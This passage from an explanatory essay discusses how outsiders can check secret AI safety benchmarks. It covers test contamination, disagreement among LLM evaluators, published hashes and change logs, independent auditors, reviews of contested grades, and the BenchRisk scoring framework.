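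Outsiders can check OpenAI's criticism of the test. In one problem, any fix fails unless it includes a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to criticise the test, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI, because they can look up the problem.

But the same openness had also contaminated the test. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Faulty checks made the contamination worse, because they required details that nobody could have worked out from the description but that a model could supply if it remembered the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

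OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate on those tasks was 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some checks accepted incomplete fixes. These percentages don't carry over to safety items, which work differently, but they are a good reason to doubt that a standards body can find all its own mistakes before a test begins.

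### When evaluators disagree

Even a safety test with perfect items can give wrong grades if its evaluator is unreliable. Messing (2026), who is affiliated with MLCommons, studied this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* by putting 36 of AILuminate's demonstration prompts to four chatbots. Three evaluator models then judged the 141 usable answers repeatedly, with varied instructions and settings. The evaluators' judgments conflicted on about 6% of the answers.

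The main analysis in the April 2026 version of the paper attributes 43.9% of the variance to evaluators' disagreement over individual answers and about 4% to the wording of their instructions. The 43.9% figure is at the low end of the 44% to 61% range that MLCommons cites. It depends heavily on the statistical method, and an alternative analysis of the same data gives 87%. In both analyses, disagreement between evaluators was the largest source of noise. Messing estimates that relying on one evaluator roughly doubles the variance. AILuminate's ensemble of models should therefore reduce this noise, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

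Adding items to a test doesn't remove all of this error. Disagreements about individual items tend to average out over a long test, but one evaluator may also be stricter than another in general. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) warns that disagreement between evaluators leaves an error that no number of extra items can reduce. Suppose the choice of 12,000 items gives a score a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and evaluators' overall strictness varies with a standard deviation of one point. The total error is

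√(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.02 points.

Doubling the number of items reduces this only to 1.01, while averaging three independent evaluators reduces it to 0.61. Differences in strictness between evaluators partly cancel out in AILuminate's ratio, because the same evaluator also judges the reference system, but not in the Excellent grade, which has a fixed threshold.

A body may try to reassure outsiders by reporting that its evaluators usually agree. But if two evaluators each flagged a random 5% of answers, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

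κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two such evaluators that agreed on 95% of answers would have a kappa of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends such measures and concludes that AI evaluators share no common definition of safety and may do better on obvious cases than on those that depend on context. An evaluator can also be consistently wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two evaluators in commercial use that gave very consistent verdicts but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. AILuminate's evaluator judges one answer at a time, which avoids that bias but not others.

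### Change logs and hashes

A body can publish its procedures, and every change to them, without revealing any test items. Changes to the evaluator particularly need a record, because a system's score can move even if its answers stay the same, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out. In an invented log entry, the body might report that on 4 March it replaced one evaluator model, that this changed 31 verdicts on 2,000 stored answers, and that an unchanged reference system's score rose from 2.0% to 2.3%. A developer whose score rose by the same amount that week would then know the likely reason.

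*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (testing bodies from nine countries and the EU), recommends numbering test versions and changing the first number only for a significant redesign. It also recommends keeping complete logs of the system's answers and the evaluator's verdicts. The guide mainly concerns tests of ability, but this advice suits safety tests equally well.

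Published hashes make it harder for a body to rewrite its records. Before a test period begins, the body can add secret random text to each hidden item and publish a separate hash for each one. After each run, it can publish a hash of the log. An auditor can later confirm that the items and verdicts are the original ones, and the body can reveal one disputed item without exposing the rest. But hashes can't show whether an item is good, so somebody independent still has to read it.

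### An auditor who may read the items

One of MLCommons' own member organisations reviewed its jailbreak prompts. An auditor would be more convincing if an accreditor or government institute appointed it for a fixed term and it took no money from developers. The standards body would be allowed to correct factual errors in the auditor's report and remove the text of test items, but not to block publication.

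The auditor can check a sample instead of reading every item. If it checks 300 random items and finds no faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all items are faulty. But 1% of 12,000 is 120 items, far more than the 13 that would rule out an Excellent grade. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 13 faulty items, the auditor would need to read about 2,500. It can find faults faster by starting with items that nearly every system fails, much as OpenAI did. It also needs a random sample, because an item that lets unsafe answers pass will look easy, and the first method would miss it.

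AI agents can do some of the reading. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used agents to investigate 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher then judged their findings. This identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same 286 identified 249. Agents would be useful for a first pass, as long as they run on the auditor's own computers and don't send hidden items to a developer. The auditor should also recalculate a few grades from the stored logs, since an arithmetic mistake can do as much damage as a faulty item.

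### Human review and contested grades

People can't read every answer, but they can read the ones that evaluators dispute. In another experiment, with 50 answers about political institutions, Messing found that the AI most often disagreed with the majority of nine human raters on the answers where AI verdicts varied most. If the same is true of safety tests, human review is most useful for disputed answers. If evaluators disputed 6% of 12,000 answers and three people spent two minutes on each disputed answer, the review would take 72 person-hours, compared with 1,200 for all the answers. Reviewers should also check some undisputed answers, because evaluators can all make the same mistake.

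Human raters disagree too. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether to spend a budget on more items or on more raters per item. When a grade falls on a boundary, adding raters for the disputed answers is probably the better choice.

A developer can contest a grade without seeing the test items. The invented chatbot, for example, missed a Good grade for specialised advice by one answer, with 30 violating answers against the reference system's 20. Its developer has no log, so it can't identify the verdict it thinks is wrong, but it can ask for the 30 answers to be reviewed again. Two reviewers who had no part in the test would read them without knowing whose chatbot wrote them, and a third would settle disagreements. If they overturned two verdicts, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 and the grade would become Good.

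The recount has to include the reference system, because the same evaluator judged both systems. If the reviewers also overturned two of the 20 verdicts against the reference system, the ratio would be 28 ÷ 18, or 1.56, and the grade would stay Fair. The reviewers should also read a sample of the chatbot's answers that the evaluator passed. Otherwise the recount could only lower the chatbot's count, which would give every developer a reason to ask for one.

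The body could then tell the developer the final grade and the type of mistake, such as overlooking a disclaimer at the end of a long answer. It could illustrate the mistake with a newly written item. Allowing only one recount per official run would prevent developers from using recounts to learn about the test.

Developers have no reason to contest a grade that is too high, so other people need a way to contest it. If a school finds that a chatbot with an Excellent grade encourages self-harm, the school should be able to send in the conversation and start a review.

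### What retired items can reveal

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs data on individual items, because total scores can't show why a test went wrong. If a standards body publishes its retired items with the answers and verdicts, outsiders can apply OpenAI's kind of audit to a safety test.

The body shouldn't choose which retired items to publish. If it retires faulty items first, the published set will make the test look worse than it was, and if it holds back embarrassing ones, the test will look better than it was. It would be fairer to retire a random share of items on fixed dates and publish all the harmless ones, using the earlier hashes to prove that none is missing. The auditor could confirm that the body withheld the others because they were dangerous.

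### The Benchmark Ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang combine secret items with open procedures in a mathematical model. A test has a validity B, which measures how well it distinguishes leading models. In simplified form, validity changes from one period to the next as

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A.

Here δ is the share of validity that the test loses, and A is the validity the body adds by renewing it. Publishing the items in use increases δ because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedures increases A because outsiders can hold the body to account. Independence from the companies under test also increases A. Under this model, the body therefore preserves more validity by keeping items secret and publishing everything else, including who governs the test, how the body chooses experts and when it retires items.

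If δ and A stay constant, validity settles at A ÷ δ. The next table illustrates this with invented values, setting δ at 0.2 for secret items and 0.4 for public ones, and A at 20 for open procedures and 12 for closed ones.

| | Open procedures | Closed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | 100 | 60 |
| Public items | 50 | 30 |

This result is theoretical. Esposito and Zhang assumed the direction of each effect, and their only data, on experts' pay, don't test the effects of secrecy. In the model, publishing items affects validity only by making the test wear out faster. The SWE-bench audits suggest that publishing items can also help people find and repair faults, which would increase A. If those repairs raised A from 20 to 45 in the example, a test with public items and open procedures would reach 112.5, which is higher than the secret test.

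Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. It recommends publishing what a test is meant to measure and some substitutes for the real items, while keeping the real items secret. It also requires the tester to carry out the test faithfully, which outsiders can't see.

### How BenchRisk scores a benchmark

BenchRisk, the rating framework on which AILuminate does well, covers some of the practices that outsiders would want to check. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* describes how BenchRisk's developers examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 measures that reduce the risk. They grouped the failures under five headings: correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness, intelligibility and longevity (how well a benchmark stays useful over time).

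Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, and each measure that a benchmark adopts cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a set percentage. The benchmark earns the difference between the original risk and what remains:

points = original severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood).

For example, BenchRisk assigns a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a test as often as they like. AILuminate doesn't offer official tests on demand, which BenchRisk counts as cutting the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. A second measure that halved the remaining likelihood would add only 0.12. BenchRisk adds up the points under each heading and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

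AILuminate scores 75 for longevity, followed by a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI at 52. The median for the 25 benchmarks other than AILuminate is 5. Most of these come from academics who published their data so that others could repeat the work, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* notes that they could raise their scores by keeping more secret. Because the longevity score rises with secrecy, it can't show whether secrecy does more good than harm. AILuminate's lowest score, 51, is for comprehensiveness.

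Several BenchRisk authors also worked on AILuminate, and the list of failures began as a record of problems with MLCommons' earlier version 0.5. BenchRisk acknowledges that starting there may have favoured the first benchmarks it scored. When five of its authors separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, with a kappa of 0.53, which BenchRisk calls moderate agreement. Disagreement of that size could easily change a score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 75 and 5.

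BenchRisk plans to let benchmark owners score themselves without requiring evidence, which is a more serious weakness for hidden tests. An owner could declare that no developer has seen the items, and outsiders would again have to take its word. An auditor with access to the items could check such declarations.

### A checklist for judging a body

Many test makers leave out even basic information that they could safely publish. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% specify which risks they don't cover.

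A buyer or regulator can ask the questions below of any body that keeps its test items secret. The questions about auditors and evaluator errors matter most, because outsiders can't use the other published information to find faults in items they haven't read.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Who writes the rules, and who pays? | The body publishes members' employers and the amount each sponsor gives |
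| What does the test leave out? | A specific list of untested risks, languages and types of use |
| Can a developer hide a bad grade? | No, the body publishes every official result |
| Which outsiders have read the hidden items? | A named auditor that the body didn't choose, with a recent public report |
| How often is the evaluator wrong? | Error rates against human judgements for each hazard, covering both missed and false violations |
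| What has changed since the last version? | A dated log showing how each change affected an unchanged system |
| What happens to old items? | The body publishes the harmless ones on fixed dates, with answers and verdicts |
| Who reviews a contested grade? | People who took no part in the test, at the request of developers or users |
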